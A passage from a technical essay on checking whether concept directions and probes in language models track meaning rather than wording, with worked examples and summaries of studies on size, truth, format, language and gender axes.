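| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 23 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 14 |
| gemma-2-9b | 42 | 24 | 22 |

Earlier layers depend more on the current word, and the last layers depend more on the next word. In Qwen3-8B, the MLPs' combined output suppressed the poles' typical words in the middle layers and promoted them again from layer 24, which is a reason to read slightly before that layer.

Averaging over many tokens is a sensible default when the score should describe a whole text. Scores at full stops alone are a useful check, because the current word can't cause differences between them. To compare content words, researchers can subtract each token's average score in the corpus. This also removes some real evidence, since "terrified" nearly always has to do with fear, so it is best to report the scores with and without the subtraction. The last token of a text is a poor choice unless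 all the texts end the same way, since its score may mainly reflect what comes next.

Justifying these choices requires three sets of texts: one to extract the direction, one to choose the layer and position, and one to report the result. Matched stories with the same setup should stay in the same set. The second set should contain texts that are hard to classify by word counts, because nearly every layer will do well on easy stories.

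The chosen layer's score will look too good if it is measured on the same texts used to choose the layer. Suppose 12 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each measurement has a standard error of 0.05, which is typical for 50 texts per pole. If the errors were independent, the best of the 12 would average about 0.83. Errors at neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller, but measuring the chosen layer on a third set of texts avoids it altogether. Researchers should also report the results for the layers on either side of the chosen one. If the result holds at layer 20 but disappears at layers 19 and 21, it is probably due to chance.

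## Separating meaning from wording with matched contexts

Word-count baselines and layer-by-layer measurements use existing texts. Researchers can learn more by writing new texts in which a concept and its usual words occur independently. Some contain both, some only the concept, some only the words, and some neither. If a direction tracks meaning, its score should depend on the concept and hardly at all on the words.

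### Four sentences about size

Suppose a size direction gives these invented scores to four sentences:

| | With "big" | Without "big" |
|---|---|---|
| Something is large | "The big truck would not fit in the garage": 0.30 | "The whale filled the whole harbour": 0.22 |
| Nothing is large | "Big Brother airs on Mondays": 0.18 | "The quiz airs on Mondays": 0.04 |

The meaning effect is the average difference between the rows. With "big" it is 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12, and without "big" it is 0.22 − 0.04 = 0.18, so the average is 0.15. The wording effect is the average difference between the columns, (0.08 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.11. The interaction is the difference between those two differences, 0.08 − 0.14 = −0.06, so "big" adds less to the score when the sentence is about something large.

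This direction follows both meaning and wording. Comparing only the truck and quiz sentences can't show that, because their difference of 0.26 is the sum of the meaning effect (0.15) and the wording effect (0.11). The whale and Big Brother sentences differ by only 0.04, which is the meaning effect minus the wording effect. With a margin that small, a ranking of ordinary text would probably mix passages about large things with passages that only have "big" in a name.

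The interaction matters because directions with similar meaning and wording effects can behave very differently. If the truck sentence scored 0.30 and the other three 0.04, the meaning and wording effects would both be 0.13, not far from the values above. But the interaction would be 0.26, and the direction would respond only to the word "big" applied to something large, not to the whale sentence.

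The sentences should match in every other respect, but these four don't. People associate whales with size, so the whale sentence's score might come from the noun. Scoring "The word 'whale' has five letters" would show how much the noun contributes. A closer match for the truck sentence is "The truck would not fit in the garage", which drops only the adjective.

Sentences with the word but without the concept are the hardest to write, because a noun with "big" in front of it usually refers to something big. That leaves names, idioms and sentences about the word itself. Using all three is best, because if the sentences all named television programmes, the test would partly measure how the direction responds to television. One set of four sentences is also weak evidence. If the 0.04 margin varied between sets with a standard deviation of 0.10, it would take 25 sets to reduce the standard error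 to 0.02, half the margin.

Some phrases don't fit either row. A big mistake has no physical size, but it is large as mistakes go. French and German also use their words for "big" here, so translating the phrase doesn't separate meaning from wording. Researchers should decide before scoring whether the concept is physical size or magnitude of any kind, and keep such phrases in a separate group. They can then compare "a big mistake" with "a serious mistake". If both score high, the direction probably covers magnitude in general. If only "a big mistake" does, the word "big" is the more likely cause.

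### A crossed test on real prompts

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this design to probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and real users' messages. Benchmark questions tend to follow rigid templates, such as multiple choice, so a probe might detect the template instead of the test.

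Devbunova crossed the two. A language model rewrote users' messages as benchmark questions, and the opening lines of conversations from MuTual, a dialogue benchmark, served as test material without a template. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified each kind of prompt as a test:

| Prompts | From a test? | Template? | Usual training | Training on all four kinds |
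|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Yes | Yes | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening lines | Yes | No | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Rewritten user messages | No | Yes | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User messages | No | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the usual training, changing the template shifts the classification by about 97 percentage points on average, while changing the prompt's origin shifts it by about 2. With training on all four kinds, the template shifts it by about 3 points and the origin by about 96. The usual probe classified almost no user messages as tests when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a template. It therefore responds to layout and not to formal language.

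The evidence that the usual probe fails is stronger than the evidence that the probe trained on all four kinds of prompt works. The MuTual prompts were opening lines from conversations, which give little sign that anyone is being tested, and they were shorter than the other prompts. DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the rewritten messages. The probe trained on all four kinds could therefore do well by recognising MuTual's short lines and DeepSeek-V3's style. Showing that it detects tests would require prompts from new sources.

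Researchers sometimes try to remove the effect of format statistically when they don't have crossed texts. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that input format alone was enough for a probe to separate types of reasoning perfectly. It recommends predicting the activations from format features, subtracting the prediction and training a new probe on what remains, but warns that this can remove real information about reasoning. If every deductive problem comes from one dataset and every inductive problem from another, subtracting the effect of the dataset also subtracts any effect of the type of reasoning.

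### Same words, different meaning

The strictest test of this kind uses exactly the same words in a different order:

> I said the mistake was mine, not hers.

> I said the mistake was hers, not mine.

Only one of these sentences admits an error. A method that counts single words must score them equally, and so must a running average of word scores at the end of the sentence. If a direction reliably scores the admission higher, its score depends on more than the individual words.

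It is easier to collect texts whose wording points to the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) did this for probes that predict three things about a user's request: whether it needs information from an outside source, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether carrying it out changes anything in the outside world. The probes use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply.

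For the test, GPT-5 wrote requests with misleading cues, and another model, Claude Sonnet 5, checked them. One of the 220 requests that passed asks how many cables are listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The title suggests that someone has to look up live inventory, but the request itself gives the number. The table shows the accuracy on the question that each request was meant to make difficult:

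| Method | Outside source (77) | Processing (70) | Outside effect (73) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 61.0% | 44.3% | 79.5% |
| Words and character sequences | 64.9% | 44.3% | 76.7% |
| Sentence embeddings | 55.8% | 55.7% | 75.3% |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7% | 67.1% | 97.3% |

Over all 220 requests, the probe was right 79.1% of the time, compared with about 62% for each text baseline. Because the cues point the wrong way, accuracy above 50% suggests that meaning usually outweighed the misleading wording. However, word counts still got 61% right on the outside-source question, so many of those requests must also contain words that point to the correct answer, which weakens this evidence.

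The probe's best result, 97% on outside effects, is also the least informative about meaning. Choo and colleagues labelled outside effects strictly by the verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" counts as having no effect even if the user intends to book one. A probe could therefore reach 97% by recognising verbs. On the other 147 requests, the probe was right 70% of the time and the baselines 53–56%, but the misleading wording affected the probe too. On the two questions those requests cover, its error rate rose from under 3% on ordinary requests to 27% and 33% on the deceptive ones.

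Probes for harmful prompts did much worse. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues found that their probes flagged harmless prompts that kept the phrasing of harmful ones. To find the cause, they had GPT-4o paraphrase these prompts to remove the typical phrasing of instructions. With prompts from the AdvBench collection, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B flagged 79% of the harmless prompts before the paraphrase and 4% after. The share fell from 76% to 17% for Gemma-3-4B and from 74% to 0.2% for Qwen2.5-14B.

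Phrasing explains most of these false alarms, since it was the only thing meant to change. Single words caused others. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that used dangerous-sounding words, such as how to "kill a Python process".

The design lacks one of the four kinds of prompt, the original harmful requests in new phrasing. GPT-4o's paraphrases may also have changed more than the instruction pattern. But the models contained the relevant information, since they answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether prompts from AdvBench and another collection were harmful. The training texts are therefore a likely cause of the probes' failure.

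### Negated statements

Negation was an early test of whether truth probes track meaning. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Levinstein and Herrmann found in 2024 that classifiers trained to separate true statements from false ones failed on negated versions of those statements. "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan" use nearly the same words, but only the second is true.

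To see how this can happen, suppose a statement's activation has two entries. The first is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false. The second is 1 if the two places in the statement belong together and −1 if they don't, whether or not the statement contains "not".

| Statement | Activation | Score on (2, 2) | Score on (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Paris is in Japan | (−1, −1) | −4 | −2 |
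| Paris is not in Japan | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −2 |

Without negation, the two entries always agree. The difference in means over the first two statements is (2, 2), which separates them but gives both negated statements a score of 0. If the second entry were twice as large in every activation, the direction would be (2, 4). The true negated statement would then score −6 and the false one 6, so the false one would rank higher.

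Training on all four statements solves the problem, because the average activation is then (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones, so the difference is (2, 0). In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed much the same explanation for real models. They described a plane with one direction that separates true from false statements whether or not they are negated, and another whose sign flips when a statement is negated.

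Researchers disagree about how general the failure is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that the failure depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Its probes were trained on affirmative statements about six topics and tested on negated ones, using models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. The paper counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, so a probe barely better than guessing would pass.

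*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that a model contains several truth directions, some of which work across many domains and others only in one. If so, a probe may fail on negated statements because its training texts led it to a narrow direction, even though the model also contains a broader one.

### Same meaning, different format

The other kind of test keeps the meaning and changes the form. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested seven relations between words, such as antonyms, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. Each prompt gives a few example pairs, such as hot/cold, and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete.

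They compared two vectors, both of which are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads:

- A function vector uses the heads that have the most influence on the answer. To find them, the researchers scrambled the examples in a prompt, then restored one head's output from intact prompts and measured how much more likely the correct answer became.
- A concept vector, in their narrower sense of the term, uses the heads whose outputs are most similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

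The heads chosen by the two methods were almost entirely different, and the top five did not overlap in any of the four models. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors grouped by format. Their average cosine similarity was 0.90 within the same question type, but vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped by relation, although format still had some influence.

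The grouping of the concept vectors is partly a product of the method, since the researchers chose the heads for exactly this property. Steering gives more independent evidence. Opiełka and colleagues mixed antonym examples with English-to-French translations in one prompt, ending with the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. They then added an antonym vector. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points:

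| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French questions | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The fragments "su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for sweet. Answers in the multiple-choice prompts began with the bracket. The function vector therefore encoded the format as well as the relation. Across the relations, function vectors had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller effects that depended less on format.

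A test in Spanish strengthens the case for an abstract antonym relation. When the examples mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, a concept vector from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, not the English one. The vector apparently represented the relation without specifying the language, which came from the prompt.

Vocabulary could still explain some of the grouping by relation. For instance, antonym prompts contain many adjectives, while category prompts repeat words like "fruit" and "colour". A closer comparison would use the same starting words for two relations, such as big/small for antonyms and big/large for synonyms.

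Not every relation had an invariant vector. In an earlier study of two Llama models, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) also looked for heads that represent "previous" and "next". Some prompts used familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and others asked for the item before or after a marker in a row of words or letters. They measured how well the similarities between each head's outputs matched the relations. The best head reached a correlation of 0.75 for antonyms, categories and translation, but no head exceeded 0.16 for "previous" and "next".

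The larger model could still do these tasks, with 98% accuracy on the lists and 62% on the rows. It may use a different method for each type, or it may represent "next" in a form that comparing cosines can't detect. For example, if a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the step from one day to the next points in a different direction each time.

### Prompt formats around the same stories

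Directions made from stories change much less across formats than function vectors do. Scherbakov and colleagues presented the same stories in five ways: on their own, as a user's message, as a chatbot's reply, and in two versions with a header that named both poles. They used only the activations of the story tokens. The average cosine between a concept's directions in two formats was 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the formats and the model.

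The directions that changed most concerned how a response is produced and presented, such as working backward from a goal, verbosity versus terseness, and mentioning one's own training. Directions for emotional and physical contrasts, such as comforting versus tormenting, changed least. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that directions for register rotate with the format while those for content remain stable. However, formality versus casualness is a contrast of register, and it was among their six most stable pairs. The directions that rotate seem to be more about procedure than register.

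This test provides little evidence about wording, because every format used the same stories. Any apologies in the stories about admitting an error therefore appeared in every format. The text around the stories was also the same for both poles, so much of its effect cancelled in the subtraction.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, instead kept the task identical and changed the text that created the contrast. Six framings presented the task as a test, and six presented it as ordinary use. Pairing them gave 36 directions for evaluation awareness in each of ten models. Two directions made with the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions made with different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.37.

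Pairs of directions that share a framing raise that average. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to what all the framing pairs share, 40% to the test framing and 32% to the ordinary one. These figures imply a cosine of about 0.27 for two directions that share neither framing. Adding tasks hardly reduces the dependence on framing, since the direction from a single task already had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction from the full set. A direction can therefore be very stable across tasks and still depend mostly on one researcher's phrasing.

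The two results are compatible because Scherbakov and colleagues changed text shared by both poles, whereas Noël changed the text that distinguished them. In the comparable test for the story directions, changing the story writer lowered the cosine to about 0.87. This drop is much smaller than Noël's, probably because each direction averages over hundreds of differently worded stories instead of one pair of framings.

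The position of the relevant passage can also matter. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer conversations in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results considerably. This is another reason to read the last token only when all the texts end the same way.

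### Same meaning in another language or notation

Scherbakov and colleagues' directions also transfer well between languages. Directions made from four languages classified stories in the fifth almost perfectly and had a median cosine similarity of about 0.95 with directions made from the fifth language alone.

Mandarin still differed consistently from the other languages. For each matched pair of stories, the researchers subtracted one story's activation from the other's, then tested whether these differences could be used to identify the language. For the median concept, the differences distinguished Mandarin stories from those in English, German, Spanish and Russian with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.99, depending on the model.

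The average Mandarin difference deviated from that of the other languages by 9–12% of the concept direction's length. This offset was partly the same for unrelated concepts, and one shared component explained 18–25% of its variation. Some of the offset could come from the tokens themselves, since the Mandarin differences were already distinct at the embedding layer. Anyone ranking contexts from several languages together should therefore check whether one language is over-represented at the top.

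Numbers allow a similar test within one language, because "17" and "seventeen" mean the same thing but have no characters in common. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) searched 17 models for single neurons that respond most strongly to some middle value and less to smaller and larger numbers. For each neuron, they recorded how its activation varied with the number, once for digits and once for number words, and correlated the two curves.

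The correlations were 0.59 to 0.70 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, and weaker in Qwen. Random neurons in the first three families had correlations of 0.30 to 0.51, perhaps because small numbers are more common in both notations. A correlation of 0.59 is therefore much weaker evidence of invariance than it would seem without this baseline. The gap above the baseline was large in Phi but modest in Ministral, a Mistral model. These results suggest that the neurons respond partly to the number itself and partly to how it is written.

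### Why translation is not enough

A direction can pass all these tests of form and still depend on cue words, because translations usually contain cue words too. For example, a direction that measured only the share of apology words in a text, in any language, would score an English apology and its Spanish translation about equally.

Scherbakov and colleagues' directions partly fit this description. In Qwen3-8B, the cooperation direction promotes the Korean words for "together" and "each other" and a Japanese word for "mutual", although none of the stories were in Korean or Japanese. Stories about cooperation use words like "together" more often, so the direction could represent a vocabulary that the model shares across languages.

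Translation is more informative when another language uses different words for the two senses of a cue. German speakers usually apologise with "Entschuldigung" but offer condolences with "Mein Beileid". If "I am sorry for your loss" scores high on the direction and its German translation doesn't, the English score probably came from the word "sorry". "Big Brother" is less useful because the programme kept its English name in many countries.

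A stronger test uses the four kinds of text in every language and format. For size, one would write the truck, whale, Big Brother and quiz sentences, or local equivalents, in each language and calculate the meaning and wording effects within that language. A direction that follows meaning should have a similar meaning effect everywhere and a wording effect near zero. If all four Mandarin scores were 0.05 lower than the English ones, both effects would be the same in the two languages, but Mandarin texts would rank too low in a mixed corpus.

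So far, probes have done better when the form changes than when the words are misleading. Most failures on misleading words come from probes trained on texts where wording and meaning were correlated, so they don't show that the models lack the concepts. Adding misleading texts to the training set can help, as it did with negated statements, but the final test then needs a kind of misleading text that wasn't in the training set. For example, a size direction trained with television titles as negative examples should be tested on idioms and sentences about the word "big".

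## Checking gender and size directions against human judgements

The matched size sentences only test whether a text about something large scores above one that mentions nothing large. A size direction should also rank an elephant above a horse and a horse above a mouse. Researchers check such rankings against people's ratings, as Hollowell did with valence and arousal ratings for emotions. Most of these comparisons use single words, because people can rate thousands of them quickly.

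### Semantic projection

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, placed words on scales using GloVe's fixed word vectors. They subtracted the vectors of "small", "little" and "tiny" from those of "large", "big" and "huge" in all nine combinations, then averaged the differences. This is the word-pair method with every possible pairing, and it gives the same axis as subtracting one average from the other:

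v = (average of e(large), e(big), e(huge)) − (average of e(small), e(little), e(tiny))

score(w) = e(w) · v

Here e(w) is the vector of the word w. Suppose the large words average (4, 1) and the small words average (1, 2), so v = (3, −1). Five invented animal vectors and invented ratings from 0 to 100 then compare as follows:

| Animal | Vector | Score | Rank by score | Human rating | Rank by rating |
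|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | (3, 1) | 8 | 1 | 95 | 1 |
| horse | (2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 70 | 2 |
| dog | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 | 40 | 3 |
| cat | (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 25 | 4 |
| mouse | (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The axis swaps the horse and the dog, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6·(1² + 1²) / (5·24) = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 agree with the ratings at least this well, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time. The studies below mostly report ordinary (Pearson) correlations, which also account for how far apart the scores are.

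Grand and colleagues chose nine categories, including animals, professions and first names, and 17 features, including size, danger and gender. About 25 people rated each category on each suitable feature, using a slider labelled with the same words as the ends of the axis. The researchers dropped four category-feature pairs, including clothing rated by size, because the raters hardly agreed with one another, and kept the other 52.

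The method compares things on one property at a time because they can be similar in one respect and different in another. Dolphins and alligators are about the same size but differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and a single similarity score between their vectors can't express both facts. The journal version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), reports that the projections recovered human judgements across various categories and properties.

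The axes are noisier than this result suggests. On average, each of the nine differences had a cosine of 0.53 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.10 for differences from another feature. But each difference shares a word with four of the others, so even six word vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another, would give 0.43. The agreement with people's ratings is therefore much better evidence for the axes than the similarity among the differences.

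### How the training text and the endpoints change the axis

In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2019) trained word vectors on three collections of Wikipedia articles: about 70 million words on nature, 50 million on transportation, and all 2 billion words of the English edition. They compared the projections with people's ratings of ten animals and ten vehicles.

They also tried two kinds of endpoint. Some axes ran between adjectives, such as "tiny" and "huge". Others ran between objects from the category itself, for example from "rat", "rabbit" and "bird" to "lion", "giraffe" and "elephant". None of these endpoint animals were among the ten that people rated. The correlations for size were:

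| Training text | Animals, object endpoints | Animals, adjective endpoints | Vehicles, object endpoints | Vehicles, adjective endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Transportation | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| All of Wikipedia | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

With object endpoints, the correlation for animals was 0.93 when the training text was the nature articles and 0.60 when it was all of Wikipedia, which contains nearly thirty times as much text. The training text can therefore affect how well an axis matches human judgements, although it made little difference for vehicles. Iordan and colleagues argue that unrelated text, such as writing about bear and bull markets, dilutes the relevant associations. In a separate test of overall similarity between animals, adding the transportation articles to the nature articles lowered the correlation with human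 judgements from 0.71 to 0.53.

The choice of endpoints had an even more consistent effect. Iordan and colleagues explain this by noting that size is relative to a category, so an ant is small for an animal but enormous next to an atom. Another possibility is that the axis partly measured exoticism, since lions, giraffes and elephants are more exotic than rats, rabbits and birds as well as larger. Such an axis could still agree with the size ratings if the larger test animals also tended to be more exotic. A size direction made from stories about elephants and mice would have the same problem.

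The correlation of 0.60 also comes from only ten animals. If we treat them as a random sample of animals, its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.89. Object endpoints did not always give the best result. For the dangerousness of animals, the best result was 0.68, from adjective endpoints and the whole of Wikipedia.

### Thirty-two scales in Llama models

Word vectors are much simpler than the activations of a language model. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, April 2026) repeated the comparison inside Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. The human ratings came from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States, which covered 360 words, such as "army" and "city", on 32 scales, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard. An average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

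To get a vector for a word, Kozlowski and Boutyline put it into four fixed prompts, including "Tell me about {word}." and a request to define it. They averaged the activations over all tokens of each prompt and then over the four prompts. They used layer 8 of the smaller model, roughly a third of the way through, and layer 40 of the larger one, roughly halfway through. For each scale, they made vectors for ten pairs of antonyms in the same way and averaged the ten differences.

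The words' projections correlated positively with the human ratings on every scale. The weakest correlations were above 0.3 and the strongest above 0.8, so an axis accounted for about a tenth to about two thirds of the variation in the ratings. The smaller model did slightly better than the larger one, and two Qwen3 models gave similar results. Using only the last token of each prompt also gave similar results.

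They also compared the scales with one another. Two scales correlate in the survey if, for example, people who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as soft. In the models, the axes for correlated scales tended to have a high cosine. Three components explained most of the variation across the 32 scales in the survey, and more than 70% of the variation in the words' projections. For the axis vectors, three components explained over 45% of the variance in the 3B model and over 33% in the 70B model. They would explain only 9% if the 32 axes were equally long and at right angles.

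In both people and models, the main component was close to a general contrast between good and bad. The other two components matched less well between people and models individually, but the three together spanned similar spaces. The overlap between axes also affected output. Steering a word toward "beautiful" made the model more likely to call it "soft", and these side effects grew with the cosine between the axes.

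This overlap makes it harder to interpret a correlation on any one scale. Suppose a soft–hard axis correlates at 0.6 with people's ratings of softness, and that both the axis and the softness ratings correlate at 0.7 with ratings of goodness. The partial correlation, which estimates the agreement among words that people consider equally good, is then

(0.6 − 0.7 · 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22

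Most of the apparent agreement about softness would then come from goodness. Computing a partial correlation like this for every scale would show how much each axis measures its own concept. People's ratings overlap in the same way, so the overlap isn't a defect of the models, but a text can score high on "soft" merely because it is about something pleasant.

### What a gender axis measures besides gender

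A gender axis also overlaps with other properties, and the amount of overlap depends on the words used to build the axis. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (Guilbeault and Desikan, November 2026) compares words' positions on gender axes with people's ratings of how concrete the words are. Concrete words such as "rock" refer to things people can perceive, unlike abstract words such as "justice". Male is the positive end of these axes, so a negative correlation with concreteness means that words closer to the male end tend to be more abstract.

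In Chinese, they scored 23,961 two-character words. An axis made from five pairs, including father/mother and boy/girl, gave a correlation of −0.11. Adding five more pairs, such as king/queen and uncle/aunt, changed it to −0.19. Single pairs varied much more, both in Chinese and in a similar test with 23,758 Dutch words:

| Language | Pairs used for the axis | Correlation with concreteness |
|---|---|---|
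| Chinese | Five pairs | −0.11 |
| Chinese | Ten pairs | −0.19 |
| Chinese | Mr/Ms only | −0.33 |
| Chinese | male/female only | 0.14 |
| Dutch | Five pairs | −0.27 |
| Dutch | man/woman only | 0.24 |
| Dutch | he/she only | 0.37 |

The words at the ends of each axis help explain the differences. The Dutch word "zij" means both "she" and "they", so the female end of the he/she axis contains words like "we" and "their". The Chinese words for "male" and "female" are common in medical writing, and the male end of that axis contains words for parts of the body, which are concrete. The Chinese word for "Mr" can also mean "teacher", and the male end of the Mr/Ms axis contains scholarly vocabulary.

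An axis can pass a direct test of gender and still correlate with concreteness. The five-pair Chinese axis ranked the male word above the female word in all 18 pairs that Guilbeault and Desikan held out, such as prince/princess, and the ten-pair axis did so in 17. Yet one of these axes correlates with concreteness nearly twice as strongly as the other.

For example, suppose vectors have one entry for maleness and one for concreteness. If the difference is (2, 1) for one pair and (2, −2) for another, the average is (2, −0.5). "Justice" at (0, −2) then scores 1 and "table" at (0, 2) scores −1, although both have a maleness entry of 0. Both seed pairs still come out in the right order, because their difference in maleness outweighs their difference in concreteness.

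Dropping one pair at a time is a simple check for such effects. For the five-pair Chinese axis, the correlation then ranged from −0.04 to −0.17. It was negative each time, which supports the claim that male-scoring words tend to be more abstract, but its size varied too much to give a precise estimate of how much more.

### Stereotype, grammar or frequency

The link between maleness and abstraction could come from what people write about men and women, or from properties of the words themselves. Stereotypes count as meaning here because they survive paraphrase and translation. For example, "a shop that sells make-up" is associated with women just as "a cosmetics store" is. Grammatical form and word frequency are part of wording because they can change while the meaning stays the same, as when "she decided" becomes "she made a decision" and a noun replaces the verb "decided".

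Guilbeault and Desikan used 12 models for English, from fixed word vectors to recent text-embedding models. The average correlation between maleness and concreteness was −0.085 for about 40,000 single words and −0.252 for about 63,000 phrases. The single-word correlation is statistically clear but tiny, accounting for less than 1% of the variation.

Frequency explains little of the result for single words. When the researchers controlled for it, in effect comparing words that are about equally common, the estimate was −0.091. For phrases, controlling for the frequency of their words shrank the estimate from −0.252 to −0.146, and also controlling for length, part of speech and other properties shrank it to −0.106. So more than half of the association for phrases may be due to these properties. They are not all features of wording, though, since they include how pleasant the words are.

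The gender scores of single words vary with part of speech. Verbs scored 0.18 standard deviations toward the male end on average and adverbs 0.22, while nouns for things such as objects and animals scored 0.12 toward the female end. Guilbeault and Desikan connect this to the stereotype that men act. Abstraction alone can't explain the pattern, because adjectives and nouns for events and states are also abstract and did not score as male.

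There may be a grammatical explanation, because the English axis includes the seed pair him/her, and "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". "Her" often comes before a noun, as in "her decision", whereas "him" rarely does. The difference between the two vectors could therefore partly separate words by their grammatical surroundings and push nouns toward the female end. Replacing him/her with his/her should reverse this effect, so computing the axis both ways would show how large it is. Another test would compare verbs with nouns that have nearly the same meaning, such as "decide" with "decision" and "move" with "movement". If the verbs consistently score as more male, the axis responds to word form.

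Grammar is unlikely to explain the whole correlation. Guilbeault and Desikan divided the English words into 35 domains, such as food nouns or verbs of communication, to compare words of the same kind. In 33 of them, the most abstract third scored as more male than the most concrete third. The correlation was also negative in all nine other languages they tested, though it was indistinguishable from zero in Indonesian. Most of those tests used no pronouns as seeds.

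Images provide evidence that doesn't depend on a word axis. Guilbeault and Desikan collected about 300 Google images for each English word and used a model to classify the faces in them. Among the roughly 36,000 words whose images contained faces, more abstract words had a slightly higher share of male faces, with a correlation of −0.07. So there seems to be a small cultural stereotype linking abstract words with men. The male scores of verbs and adverbs are weaker evidence of it, because they could come from the grammar of the seed words.

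### Stereotypes in a sentence

A stereotyped word can also affect the score of a sentence that says nothing about anyone's gender. In October 2026, Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, collected 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as cosmetics stores and woodworking. They checked their labels with a score computed in GloVe:

δ(w) = (average cosine of w with the female seeds) − (average cosine of w with the male seeds)

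The female seeds were "she", "her", "female", "woman" and "girl", and the male seeds were "he", "his", "male", "man" and "boy". If every vector has length 1, δ is the dot product of w with the vector obtained by subtracting the average male seed from the average female seed, so it is another form of semantic projection. The sign of δ matched the label for all 124 concepts. This agreement is less impressive because most of the concepts came from earlier work on gender associations in word vectors, and some scores were as close to zero as 0.003.

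Chen and colleagues then gave four base models sentences like this one:

> Someone walked past a cosmetics store.

They measured the odds that the next word would be female ("she" or "female") rather than male ("he" or "male"), and compared them with the odds after "Someone was walking down the street." Merely mentioning a concept shifted the log-odds toward the stereotyped gender by 0.66 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. This was 81% of the 0.81 shift from sentences in which the person engaged with the concept, for instance by shopping at the store.

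Some of the shift for individual concepts comes from phrasing. Sentences that mentioned neutral places and activities, such as a coffee shop, also moved the odds slightly toward female words. That offset cancels in the average over female and male concepts, so it doesn't explain the 0.66.

A final-layer score on a word-pair gender direction is an average of such log-odds, so the cosmetics sentence should score as more female than the street sentence, although the person could be of any gender. The cause is probably meaning rather than wording, since a paraphrase of "cosmetics store" should have a similar effect. But the direction would be responding to the store, and it would mislead anyone who used it to infer the person's gender.

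### From isolated words to contexts

People in these studies rated isolated words and phrases. When a direction agrees with their ratings, the model's vectors contain knowledge such as the fact that elephants are larger than mice. That doesn't establish that the direction ranks contexts by meaning, because a context can override what its words usually suggest:

> The elephant hung from her key ring.

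> The mouse balloon towered over the parade.

In the invented example above, "elephant" scores 8 and "mouse" scores 1. A direction that only carried these word scores into the context would rank the key ring first, while people judging the size of the object described would rank the balloon first. Fixed prompts like "Tell me about {word}." can't test for this difference, because nothing in them changes the size of the thing.

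Researchers could run a more informative test by asking people to rate the objects described in a few hundred such contexts. They could then compare those ratings with the direction's scores and with the average scores of the same words in isolation. If the direction follows meaning, its scores should agree with the ratings much better than the word averages do. For gender, people could separately rate how likely the person is to be a woman and how feminine the scene seems. The cosmetics store should affect the scene rating much more, so a direction whose scores agree only with that rating is measuring stereotypes rather than the person's gender.

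## Testing whether the model uses the direction

A direction can rank texts perfectly even if the model never uses it. Suppose a model's activations have two entries, both high in texts about women and low in texts about men. If later layers use only the first entry to choose between "she" and "he", a direction along the second will still rank the texts correctly, but changing the second entry won't change the pronoun. The scores are computed from the activations alone, so they can't show whether later layers use the direction.

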